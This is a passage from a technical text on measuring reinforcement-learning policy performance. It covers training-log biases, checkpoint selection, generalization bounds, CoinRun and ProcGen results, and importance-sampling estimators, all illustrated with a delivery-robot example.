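Ordinary training programs often break the conditions for an unbiased reading because many update the policy after a fixed number of steps, even in the middle of an episode. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin at the far end of a level. They collected 256 steps from each copy of the game between updates, so every episode longer than that mixed at least two policies. A good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. The mixing matters little if each update changes the policy only slightly.

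Parallel simulation can cause a larger error. Suppose 100 simulated robots set out together, a breakdown ends an episode after 5 minutes, and a successful delivery takes 20. Every episode that finishes in the first 19 minutes is a failure. A log that groups episodes by finishing time will show too high a failure rate just after the start, whatever the policy. Grouping episodes by starting time, and waiting for every episode to finish, removes the error.

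A trainer may also match environments to the agent's ability, choosing harder ones as it improves. Cobbe and colleagues mention this option but chose not to use it, for simplicity. If a robot is always given routes that it completes about half the time, its logged success rate will stay near 0.5 however much it learns.

### Exploration noise, extra rewards and time limits

Agents usually act more randomly in training than in deployment, because they have to try actions to learn about them. Suppose the trainer replaces 1% of the robot's actions with random ones, an episode has 100 steps, and one random action in ten ruins the delivery. The robot avoids a ruinous action for a whole episode with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. A policy that would deliver 93.5% of parcels without the random actions then has a delivery rate of about 84.6% in the training log.

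Training returns can also overstate how well a policy will perform when it is deployed without random sampling. In Keshari's results for the game Miner, trained networks did far better when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one. Whether the training record overstates or understates performance depends on the task, so engineers can't correct it with a standard allowance for noise and have to run the policy as they mean to deploy it.

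Noise in the agent's actions can also lower the logged score while improving what the agent learns. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and replaced the agent's action with a random one at a fixed rate. This raised scores on new levels more than the standard remedies for overfitting that they tried, such as penalties on large weights. They also trained the noisy agents for twice as long as most of the others, so the extra training may explain part of the advantage.

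An agent rewarded only at the doorstep may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, so trainers often add rewards for partial progress. The logged return then no longer measures deliveries alone. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0.05 for each of ten waypoints. One policy passes every waypoint and delivers the parcel in 80% of episodes, and fails before the first waypoint in the rest. Another always passes all ten waypoints but delivers only 70% of its parcels. Both have an average return of 1.2, so that figure can't show which policy delivers more.

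An episode's return may combine several measures, such as whether the agent finishes and how quickly. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) uses MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles in which an agent that finishes at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/t_max, and one that runs out of time earns nothing. With a limit of 240 steps, an average return of 0.55 could come from an agent that always finishes at step 120, or from one that finishes at step 60 in 71% of episodes and fails in the rest.

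When the training objective differs from the quantity of interest, the simple remedy is to record both. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) trained some of their obstacle-avoiding robots to keep a large minimum distance from obstacles, because a collision count gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, but they reported the collision rate.

Time limits leave some episodes without a result. Suppose that out of 100 episodes, the robot delivers in 78, breaks down in 12 and is still driving at the limit in 10. Dropping the unfinished episodes gives a success rate of 0.87, and counting them as failures gives 0.78. With unlimited time, the success rate over these 100 episodes could be anything from 0.78 to 0.88.

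For discounted returns the effect of a time limit has a known maximum. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, stop each simulated episode after

> H = log_γ( ε(1 − γ) / (2R_max) )

steps, where R_max is the largest reward per step. Everything after that point adds at most ε/2 to the return. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, H is about 756 steps. A robot that always breaks down at step 800 would lose almost nothing by this measure, which is another reason to log undiscounted results.

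### The best of 20 checkpoints

Training programs save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and engineers deploy the one with the best score. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 0.80, and the engineers run each on 50 episodes. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057. The largest of 20 independent normal variables is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would average about 0.91. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.90. The engineers would therefore overestimate the deployed policy's success rate by about ten points on average, even if all 1,000 episodes were run and scored correctly.

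An ordinary confidence interval around the best score does not correct the bias from selecting the highest-scoring checkpoint. The best checkpoint succeeds in at least 46 of its 50 episodes with probability 0.31, and the Wilson interval for 46 out of 50 starts at 0.81, which is above the true success rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in 31% of cases.

The checkpoints of a real run differ in true success rate, so choosing the one with the highest score improves performance somewhat. If these rates have a standard deviation of 0.03 around a mean of 0.80, then under the normal approximation the highest-scoring checkpoint has an average score of 0.92 and an average true rate of 0.83. Selection therefore raises the true rate by about 3 percentage points, although the score is 12 points above the mean.

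One could widen the interval to cover all 20 checkpoints at once by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(40/δ) in Hoeffding's margin. For n = 50 and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 0.26, so a best score of 0.90 would guarantee only 0.64. The margin is so wide because it has to hold for every checkpoint, including the 19 that will not be deployed.

Engineers can get an unbiased score for the checkpoint they choose by running it on a separate final sample. With 1,000 episodes in total, they could run each of 20 checkpoints on 25 episodes, choose one, and run that one on 500 new episodes. The final score would have a standard error of about 0.018, but the choice would be slightly less reliable because fewer episodes went into it. The score stays unbiased only if the engineers accept the result. If they dislike it and test the runner-up too, the final sample becomes part of the selection, and they need a new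 one.

The same bias arises when people pick the best random seed, the best learning rate or the highest point of a training curve. Wang and colleagues trained each policy in their simulations at two learning rates and kept the version with the higher training reward. This selection slightly inflates their training scores but not their test scores, which come from fresh random numbers.

### Reusing episodes for many policies

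Twenty checkpoints are a small set to choose from, but a training algorithm in effect selects from an enormous set of policies, using the same episodes that make up the log. In supervised learning, a sample can support such a search because every classifier can be tested on the same labelled photograph. Kearns, Mansour and Ng explain in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* why an ordinary episode can't be used to test every policy in the same way. Two policies may soon choose different actions, and from then on an episode of the first gives little information about the second.

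Estimating the success rates of 1,000 policies to within ±0.05, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,120 samples if each sample can be used to evaluate every policy. If each policy needs its own episodes, it takes about 2.1 million episodes in total.

Kearns and colleagues use trajectory trees to reuse the same experience for evaluating different policies. They simulate both actions from the starting state, then both actions from each resulting state, and so on to the horizon. Following any policy gives a single path through the tree, and the rewards along it are one fair sample of that policy's return. Kearns and colleagues prove that the number of trees needed to estimate every policy's return grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. For infinite sets of policies, it grows with the VC dimension, the size of the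 largest set of situations on which the policies can produce every possible combination of actions.

A tree with a horizon of H steps has about 2^H branches. With a horizon of 10, each tree takes 2,046 simulator calls. The 2,120 trees therefore take 4.3 million calls, compared with 21 million for separate episodes of the 1,000 policies. With a horizon of 20, however, the trees take 4.4 billion calls and the separate episodes take 42 million. Kearns and colleagues suggest growing only the branches that the search for a good policy visits.

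Ng and Jordan avoid the exponential growth by taking the random-number generator out of the simulator. In their method, PEGASUS, the simulator is a fixed function that takes the state, the action and a random number and returns the next state. For the delivery robot, a pedestrian might step into the road whenever the number is below 0.1. A scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers, one for each step. Once the engineers have fixed m scenarios, each policy has exactly one return on each, and the average of these m returns estimates the policy's expected return.

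With a finite set of actions, the number of scenarios needed to estimate all policies accurately at once grows only polynomially with the horizon and does not depend on the number of states. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Ng and Jordan show that a simple set of policies is not enough to ensure accurate estimates. Accuracy then also depends on how the programmer uses the random numbers, and simpler simulators generally give more accurate estimates.

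Testing policies on the same fixed scenarios also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one policy succeeds in 82% of scenarios and another in 80%, and their outcomes differ in only 4%. The variance of the difference is about 0.04 per scenario, compared with 0.31 for independent episodes, so an eighth as many runs give the same precision. The method needs a simulator that lets a programmer set the random numbers, because tests on real streets can't repeat events exactly, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a given moment.

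When training reuses a fixed set of scenarios, a policy can overfit to them, as in supervised learning. A search over policies can find one that suits the m lists of random numbers behind those scenarios and little else. For example, a robot might swerve at step 40 because a dog runs out at that step in scenario 12. Game levels generated from numbered seeds are reusable scenarios of this kind.

### Bounds that hold for every policy in a set

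How closely a policy can fit its scenarios depends on how many patterns of success the available policies can produce. Wang and colleagues use the same separation of policy and randomness, which they call reparameterisation, to apply two standard measures from supervised learning. For a finite list of possible next states, they add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each state's probability and choose the state with the largest sum. This selects each state with the correct probability, and the random numbers do not depend on the policy.

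Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of policies can fit pure chance. Toss a fair coin for each of n scenarios, writing σ_i = 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and look for the policy that does well on the heads and badly on the tails:

> Rad = E[ max over π of (1/n) Σ σ_i R_i(π) ]

where R_i(π) is the return of π in scenario i. A single policy can't adapt to the coins, so its Rad is 0. If the set contains a policy for every possible pattern of successes and failures, one of them succeeds on exactly the heads, and Rad is 1/2. The gap between average and expected return is at most Rad plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, for all policies in the set at once and with high probability.

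To calculate Rad for neural networks, Wang and colleagues assume that the environment, the reward and the policy respond smoothly to small changes. Their bound is then proportional to β√(m/n), where m is now the number of policy parameters. The factor β contains the sum over steps t of

> γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1)

in which ν limits how much a small difference in state can grow in one step. For 128 steps without discounting, the sum is about 1,190 if ν = 0.9 and about 22 million if ν = 1.1. Returns between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so for realistic networks a bound of this size is useless as a forecast. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why large networks generalise.

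A bound on the generalization gap may indicate which changes widen the gap. In one set of simulations, with 128 training episodes of 128 steps each, the gap was 0.204 for a policy with 65,600 parameters, 0.183 for one with twice as many, and 0.418 for one with 1.1 million. From the smallest policy to the largest, the bound's factor of √m, where m is the number of parameters, grew about fourfold, while the measured gap about doubled. Smoother policies had somewhat smaller gaps, 0.471 for the smoothest and 0.554 for the least smooth.

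PAC-Bayes bounds use a different measure, the distance that training moved the policy from where it started. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing any training environments, the engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies, the prior. Training produces a second distribution P, and in use the robot draws its policy from P. In the form that Majumdar and colleagues use for costs between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

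> expected cost ≤ training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

for N training environments. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if training left the distribution unchanged and grows as P concentrates on policies that P₀ considered unlikely. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, settling on a single one costs ln 50, or 3.9. The prior does not have to be correct. A bad one makes the bound wide, but the bound still holds.

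Suppose the delivery robot fails in 5% of N = 100 training environments, KL is 1 and δ = 0.01. The square-root term is 0.21, so the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.26. A tighter version limits the divergence between the training cost and the expected cost, and solving it numerically lowers the guarantee to 0.19. The PAC-Bayes bound in Wang and colleagues has larger constants, which give a margin of 0.94 for the same numbers. The version of the theorem can therefore determine whether the guarantee is useful.

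### Guaranteed and measured success of robots

Majumdar and colleagues calculated such guarantees for simulated robots and compared them with measured performance. Their first robot was a wheeled vehicle that drove at a constant 2.5 metres per second through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders, steering by distances sensed in 20 directions. A collision during the 5-second run counted as failure. They started with a uniform prior over 50 candidate steering rules, optimised the distribution over these rules to minimise the bound, and estimated the true success rate from 100,000 new fields.

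| Training environments | Guaranteed success (99% confidence) | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The extra environments hardly improved the robot, but they let the engineers guarantee a higher success rate. In a second experiment, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the 50 rules with a continuous family that had ten adjustable parameters. With 100 training environments, the measured success rate rose to 92.5%, but the guarantee fell to 77.6%. Choosing the robot with the higher guarantee would therefore have meant choosing the slightly worse one.

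Testing a robot on new environments can also give a guarantee. If the first robot had succeeded in 91 of 100 new fields, an exact binomial calculation would have put its success rate above 82% with the same 99% confidence. The PAC-Bayes guarantee was therefore about as strong as one from testing on 100 more fields. In this simulator a run takes a hundredth of a second, so skipping those tests saves almost nothing. When environments are hard to collect, as with hand-collected objects, using the same ones for training and for the guarantee could save a good deal of work.

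Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural-network grasping policy for a robot arm on 2,000 objects and guaranteed that 70.6% of its grasps would succeed. They also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guarantee of 88.6%, and flew the drone through real obstacles, where 18 of 20 flights succeeded. This agrees with the guarantee, but an exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.68 to 0.99, so 20 flights were too few to reveal a moderate shortfall. The theorem also assumes that the training and test environments come from the same distribution, but the drone was trained in simulation and tested in real environments.

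These guarantees apply to the average over policies drawn from P, so an engineer who draws one steering rule and installs it permanently may get one that is worse than average. The guarantees also apply only to episodes of the same length as those in training. If a vehicle had a 91.3% chance of getting through each stretch of cylinders, independently of the others, it would have only about a 40% chance of getting through ten in a row.

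### How many training environments are enough

The best-known measurements of how closely agents fit their training environments date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are small by today's standards. Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train CoinRun agents for 256 million steps each, with one agent on an unlimited supply of levels and the others on sets of 100 to 16,000. They averaged each final agent's results over 10,000 episodes, on training levels and on new ones, and repeated the whole experiment five times with new sets of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small three-layer network and by a deeper one.

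| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the small network, ranking the agents by training score would almost reverse their order on new levels. The agent trained on 100 levels had the best training score and the worst score on new levels. The small network's gap between training and new-level scores was still 1.7 points at 16,000 levels, where each level had come up roughly 125 times. For the deeper network, the gap at 16,000 levels was 0.3 points, well within the variation between repeats. The number of levels needed to close the gap therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

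The effect of adding training levels depends even more on the task. In a maze game from the same experiments, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that training scores rose with the number of training levels in many of the 16 ProcGen games. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. They explain the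 rise by suggesting that easy levels prepare the agent for hard ones, and a larger set has more levels that can do this. A training score that rises after engineers add environments may therefore be a sign of better generalisation, while a rise on the same environments may only mean a closer fit.

In one experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and went back to the first after a failure, as in many older benchmarks. Training scores rose in most games, and the agents seemed to master the first several levels. But when the experimenters shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general, which an engineer could not have seen from the training curve alone.

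The size of the gap between training and test performance on ProcGen depends partly on the number of training levels chosen for the benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels, or 200 in easy mode, because agents are just beginning to generalise at around that number. The resulting gap is useful for comparing algorithms, but it does not estimate how much performance a robot trained on thousands of routes would lose in deployment.

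Training on more environments helps less if the agent can't tell them apart. Irpan and Song describe a simulated robot that senses only the positions and speeds of its joints, while gravity varies between environments. No single policy that reacts only to the current reading is best under both weak and strong gravity, so training settles on a compromise that depends on which environments are in the sample. Similarly, a delivery robot without a rain sensor would have to use one braking distance in all weather. Its training score could be mediocre and the gap between its training and deployment performance small. Adding routes would change neither, but the robot would score higher if it could sense the rain or remember how its last few stops went.

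### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Agents trained on a few hundred game levels still overfit, as Keshari (2026) showed for the game heist. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found almost no gap for language models on benchmark questions.

The two findings are compatible. A language model has already been trained on a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may need to learn much less from each task than a network that starts with no knowledge of its environment. But the language-model comparison used training and test sets made up of the same kind of benchmark questions. An agent that trains repeatedly on a few hundred software tasks, each taking hours, more closely resembles the CoinRun agents with small training sets, so the benchmark result is weak evidence that such an agent would have no generalization gap.

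The order of episodes in a training log can help because it shows which returns came from an agent's first visit to an environment, before its policy could have fitted that environment. If the engineers drew the environments at random from the full training distribution, each first-visit return is an unbiased estimate of J_train for the policy at that moment. This is why Cobbe and colleagues could treat the training curve on unlimited levels as a reasonable stand-in for a test on new ones. If a model trains on each task only once, its log contains only first visits, although a language model may have seen some of the tasks in pretraining.

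With 200 environments and 4,000 episodes, the robot first visits nearly all the environments early in training, when it still performs poorly. The engineers can hold out some environments and test the finished policy on them. If success rates differ between environments with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 50 held-out environments give a standard error of 0.028, however many episodes the robot runs in each. That is enough to detect a gap of 30 points, like the one in CoinRun with 100 levels. The robot's gap of two points would be too small to detect, and reducing the standard error to half a point would take 1,600 new environments.

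## Reweighting episodes drawn from another distribution

More environments like the ones in training can't show how the robot will do in a wetter town. The engineers' log does contain some wet episodes, though, and if they know how often it rains in the town, they can count each wet episode for more and each dry one for less. This is importance sampling. Write Q for the distribution that produced the episodes and P for the one of interest. If an episode x has return R(x), then

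> E_P[R] = Σ P(x) R(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · R(x) = E_Q[wR]

The ratio w = P/Q is the importance weight, and the average of wR over episodes from Q is an unbiased estimate of the expected return under P.

The derivation holds only if every episode that is possible under P has positive probability under Q, because otherwise the second sum leaves it out. The drought log fails this condition, so weighting its episodes recovers only the dry part of the forecast. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from thin overlap, where Q produces the necessary episodes but rarely. More data eventually fixes thin overlap, but changing the weights can't make up for episodes that Q never produces.

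### The robot's forecast for a wetter town

Suppose the finished policy has run 1,000 episodes under training conditions, with 855 successes in 900 dry episodes and 60 in 100 wet ones. A dry episode has weight 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and a wet one 0.4/0.1 = 4. The forecast is

> (0.67 × 855 + 4 × 60) / 1,000 = 0.81

which is the true success rate in the town, because these counts match the robot's true success rates exactly. The calculation assumes that the mix of weather is the only thing that changes. If the town's wet streets are also steeper, the 60% doesn't apply there, and weights for the weather can't correct it. The engineers also need the right figure for the rain. If it rains in 45% of episodes and they use 40%, their forecast will be 1.75 points too high.

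A real log would rarely contain exactly 100 wet episodes. With 110 wet episodes and the same success rate in each kind of weather, the forecast above would rise to 0.83, although nothing suggests that the robot has improved. The weights in that log add up to 1,033. Self-normalised importance sampling divides the weighted successes by this sum instead of by the number of episodes, which gives 0.80. Since there are only two kinds of weather, the engineers can also average the two success rates in the town's proportions, which gives 0.81 however many wet episodes the log contains.

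| Estimate from 1,000 episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Training episodes, ordinary weighting | 0.026 |
| Training episodes, self-normalised weighting | 0.022 |
| Training episodes, weighted by weather group | 0.020 |
| Fresh deployment episodes, plain average | 0.012 |

Even with weighting by group, the engineers would need about 2.6 times as many training episodes as deployment episodes to reach the same accuracy. About 95% of the variance comes from the 100 wet episodes, so adding 100 more wet ones would lower the standard error to 0.0145, almost as much as doubling the whole log would.

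The usual summary of this cost is the effective sample size. In theory it is n/E_Q[w²], and from a log people calculate it as

> ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.67² + 0.1 × 4² = 2, so the effective sample size is 500, a figure that depends only on the weights, not the returns. A plain average of 500 deployment episodes would have a standard error of 0.0175, which is smaller than that of any of the weighted estimates. The weights are largest in wet weather, where the outcomes also vary most, so the 1,000 episodes give an estimate of the robot's success rate only about as precise as 380 deployment episodes would.

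Ordinary weighting is unbiased, whereas self-normalised weighting has a small bias because it divides one random quantity by another. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that, for returns between −1 and 1, the bias and mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate are each at most 4E_Q[w²]/n. For the robot, this limit is 0.008, and the actual bias is about 0.0003. A self-normalised estimate also stays within the range of the observed returns, while an ordinary weighted average of successes and failures can exceed 1.

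### Weights for whole episodes

Engineers may also want to evaluate a new policy from episodes that an old one produced. If the environment has not changed, its unknown factors in the probability of an episode cancel in the ratio P/Q, and only the policies' factors remain. With β for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy, the weight is

> w = Π π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t)

The engineers can compute an episode's weight without modeling pedestrians or rain, as long as the log includes the probability with which β chose each action. If the dynamics have also changed, their factors no longer cancel, and the engineers also need the ratio of the transition probabilities in deployment to those in training.

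Suppose the robot has two options at every step, and the old policy picks each with probability 0.5 while the new one picks the first with probability 0.7. Each step multiplies the episode's weight by 1.4 or 0.6, and the mean square of that factor is (1.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 1.16. The steps are independent in this example, so the mean squared weight of an episode with H steps is 1.16^H, which is about 4.4 for 10 steps, 1,700 for 50, and 2.8 million for 100. A thousand episodes would have an effective sample size of about 230 if each had 10 steps, and about 0.6, less than one episode from the new policy, if each had 50.

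The mean squared weight can grow much faster with continuous actions. Suppose both policies choose a steering angle from normal distributions with the same variance, and the new policy steers one standard deviation further left on average. By a formula that Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove, the mean squared weight then grows by a factor of e per step, reaching about 22,000 after ten steps. If the new policy's variance is instead at least twice the old one's, the mean squared weight is infinite.

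Reweighting can leave enough usable episodes when the policy changes only slightly. In the earlier example of exploration noise, the trainer replaced 1% of the robot's actions with random ones in episodes of 100 steps. If the policy is otherwise deterministic and the random actions always differ from its own choices, about 37% of the episodes contain no random action. Those episodes each get a weight of 2.7 and the rest get 0, so 1,000 noisy episodes can estimate the noise-free success rate about as well as 366 new ones. With 10% random actions, only about one episode in 38,000 would be usable. Noise-free episodes can't be reweighted to estimate the success rate with noise, even if there is little noise, because they contain no data on what happens after any other action.

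Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, shorten the product by dropping the factors for states where the choice of action hardly affects the return. Suppose only 10 of the robot's 50 decisions matter, and in the other 40 it is choosing between two equally good sides of an empty pavement. Dropping those 40 factors reduces the mean squared weight from 1,700 to 4.4. One of their two ways of finding such states fits a model of the environment and drops a state if all its actions have nearly the same estimated value, so a wrong model can introduce bias. State-based importance sampling consistently lowered the variance and improved accuracy in their four test domains.

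### Weighting each reward separately

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the weight of the whole episode, so actions that the robot takes at step 50 affect the weight of a reward from step 10. Per-decision importance sampling gives each reward only the factors up to its own step:

> Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t · (product of the action ratios from step 1 to step t)

It is also unbiased, because later actions can't change earlier rewards. In the two-action example, the weight on a reward at step 10 has a mean square of 4.4 even if the episode continues to step 50. But it doesn't help for a robot that earns its only reward on delivery, since the weight on that reward still includes every factor.

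Per-decision weighting can have higher variance than ordinary weighting, even though it uses shorter products. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) gives a two-step example in which the variance is 0.12 with ordinary weighting and 0.2448 with per-decision weighting.

An example with one decision shows the cause. The robot earns 1 for collecting a parcel and then turns left or right. The old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.7. Suppose turning left earns another 1 and turning right earns nothing more. Ordinary weighting gives 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 after a left turn and 0.6 after a right turn, with a variance of 1.21. Per-decision weighting does not reweight the first reward, so it gives 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 or 1, with a variance of 0.49. Now suppose turning left earns −1 instead,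 because the parcel falls into the canal. The return after a left turn is 0, so ordinary weighting gives 0 or 0.6, with a variance of 0.09. Per-decision weighting gives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 or 1, and its variance is still 0.49. Ordinary weighting has the lower variance in this case because it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same weight, so they cancel, whereas per-decision weighting multiplies them by 1 and 1.4.

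Liu and colleagues trace the effect to the covariance between weighted rewards at different steps. They prove that per-decision weighting can't be worse than ordinary weighting if the weights are positively correlated with the weighted rewards. They expect this correlation when the target policy is close to optimal, because such a policy favours episodes with high rewards. Under some conditions, the variance of ordinary weighting grows exponentially with the horizon, while that of per-decision weighting grows only polynomially. Weighting by the ratio of how often two policies visit each state can avoid the exponential growth in more cases, but it requires estimating those ratios first.

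Self-normalising does not remove the growth with the horizon either. When one episode has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's return. With few episodes, the estimate is also biased towards the old policy's performance. With a single episode, dividing by its weight cancels the weight and leaves the unweighted return.

### How many episodes it takes

Two measures of the distance between P and Q lead to quite different sample sizes. The first, the chi-squared divergence, is the mean squared weight minus 1. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that it equals n times the variance of the ordinary estimate when every episode has a return of 1. In that case the correct value is 1, and the estimate is the average weight. For the two policies over 100 steps, a standard error of 0.1 would require 280 million episodes.

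The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean of log w over episodes from P. For the two policies it is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.0823 per step. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when log w doesn't vary too much under P. One of its examples uses the same probabilities, 0.5 and 0.7, over 100 draws.

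| Steps | Mean squared weight | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1,700 | 61 |
| 100 | 2.8 million | 3,700 |

The two columns differ because the mean squared weight under Q equals the mean weight under P, and a few enormous weights can dominate a mean. Over 100 steps, the new policy usually picks the first option about 70 times, and such an episode has a weight of about 3,700. But about half of the mean squared weight, and therefore much of the variance, comes from episodes where the first option is picked at least 85 times. The old policy produces one of these in about four trillion episodes, so no log will contain one. The estimate doesn't need them, because the new policy produces only one in about 2,500 episodes and they hardly affect its success rate.

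Even 3,700 episodes may not be enough for an accurate estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the required sample size as exp(KL + O(s)), where s is the typical variation of log w under P. Over 100 steps s is 3.9, and changing the exponent by one s in either direction gives a range from about 80 to 180,000 episodes. In a log of 3,700 episodes from the old policy, the most first options chosen in any one episode is usually 67 or 68. The new policy exceeds 67 in about 70% of its episodes, so the log would have no examples of most of what it does. Even a million episodes would leave out about a fifth. An engineer could use exp(KL) to rule out a log that is far too small, but should want many times that number of episodes before trusting the estimate.

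### Clipping the weights

A common response to large weights is to clip them, replacing w with min(w, C). For returns between 0 and 1, this can only lower the ordinary estimate, by at most the average of max(w − C, 0). If the engineers clip the wet weight from 4 to 2, the robot's forecast falls from 0.81 to 0.69 and its standard error from 0.026 to 0.012. With 1,000 episodes, this increases the mean squared error because the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance. Clipping at 2 reduces the mean squared error only in logs of fewer than about 38 episodes.

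Clipping and then self-normalising moves the robot's forecast the other way, to 0.86, because the clipped weights correspond to a town where 25% of episodes are wet, and the robot does better there than in the real town. Engineers who clip should work out which population their clipped weights correspond to, and ideally report the estimate for several values of C. If the estimate keeps changing as C rises, it depends on the few episodes with the largest weights.

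### High-confidence lower bounds

Before deploying a policy, a careful engineer may want a number that its expected return exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls this problem high-confidence off-policy evaluation. For 1,000 training episodes with a weighted average of 0.81, the robot's lower bound depends a good deal on the method:

| Method | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
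|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Sample variance | 0.77 |
| Maurer and Pontil's inequality | Sample variance and largest possible weight | 0.70 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Largest possible weight | 0.66 |
| Cantelli's inequality | Mean squared weight | 0.62 |

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) recommends the last of these bounds, Cantelli's, although it is the weakest here. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is the estimate minus √((1 − δ)E_Q[w²]/(δn)). It requires only that the mean squared weight be finite, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires a maximum weight, which often doesn't exist when actions are normally distributed. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) also analyses weights that cannot exceed 1/λ, where the engineer chooses the constant λ. It bounds the resulting bias and the sampling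 error separately, using Maurer and Pontil's inequality for the sampling error.

Strict bounds become too wide to be useful at long horizons. For the two policies over 50 steps, the largest possible weight is 1.4^50, or about 20 million. With 1,000 episodes and returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin is about 780,000 and Cantelli's is 5.6. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations instead. *Bootstrapping with Models* cites evidence that bounds from resampling the weighted returns need about a tenth as much data as strict inequalities. But resampling can only reuse the episodes in the log. If the log contains none of the episodes that would get large weights, both the normal approximation and the bootstrap will give a narrow interval around a wrong value.

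### Signs of trouble in the weights

A small effective sample size (ESS) is a clear warning that a handful of episodes determine the estimate, as when 1,000 episodes give an ESS of 8. However, the measured ESS can't fall below 1, so it makes a very bad log look better than it is. In the 50-step example, the theoretical value is 0.6. For cases where the mean squared weight is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests a second version of ESS, n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. For the robot's forecast, this version gives an ESS of about 730 instead of 500.

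The estimated standard error is a worse guide. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated their 100-draw example with up to a million samples, always using a return of 1 so that they knew the right answer. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, although the true standard error is still 1.67 with a million samples. They also prove that anyone who stops sampling once the estimated variance falls below a tolerance ε will very probably stop by a sample size that depends only on ε, however different P and Q are. The proven limit on that size is around 10^303 for ε = 0.1, so the theorem shows that the test is flawed in principle but does not predict when it will fail in practice.

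Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and mention 0.01 as a possible threshold. In their example, this share correctly stayed large while the sample was too small. In the robot's log, the largest share is a wet episode's 0.4%, well below the threshold.

No check on the recorded weights can reliably detect a region that the log missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own test that applies directly to the robot. Suppose half of the deliveries in the new town go through an underpass that only 1 in 10,000 training episodes used. Episodes through the underpass would have a weight of 5,000 and all the others 0.5. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no underpass episodes. In that case every recorded weight is 0.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible, and the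 largest share of the total weight is 0.1%. The self-normalised estimate is then the plain average, which covers only the half of the town's deliveries that avoid the underpass.

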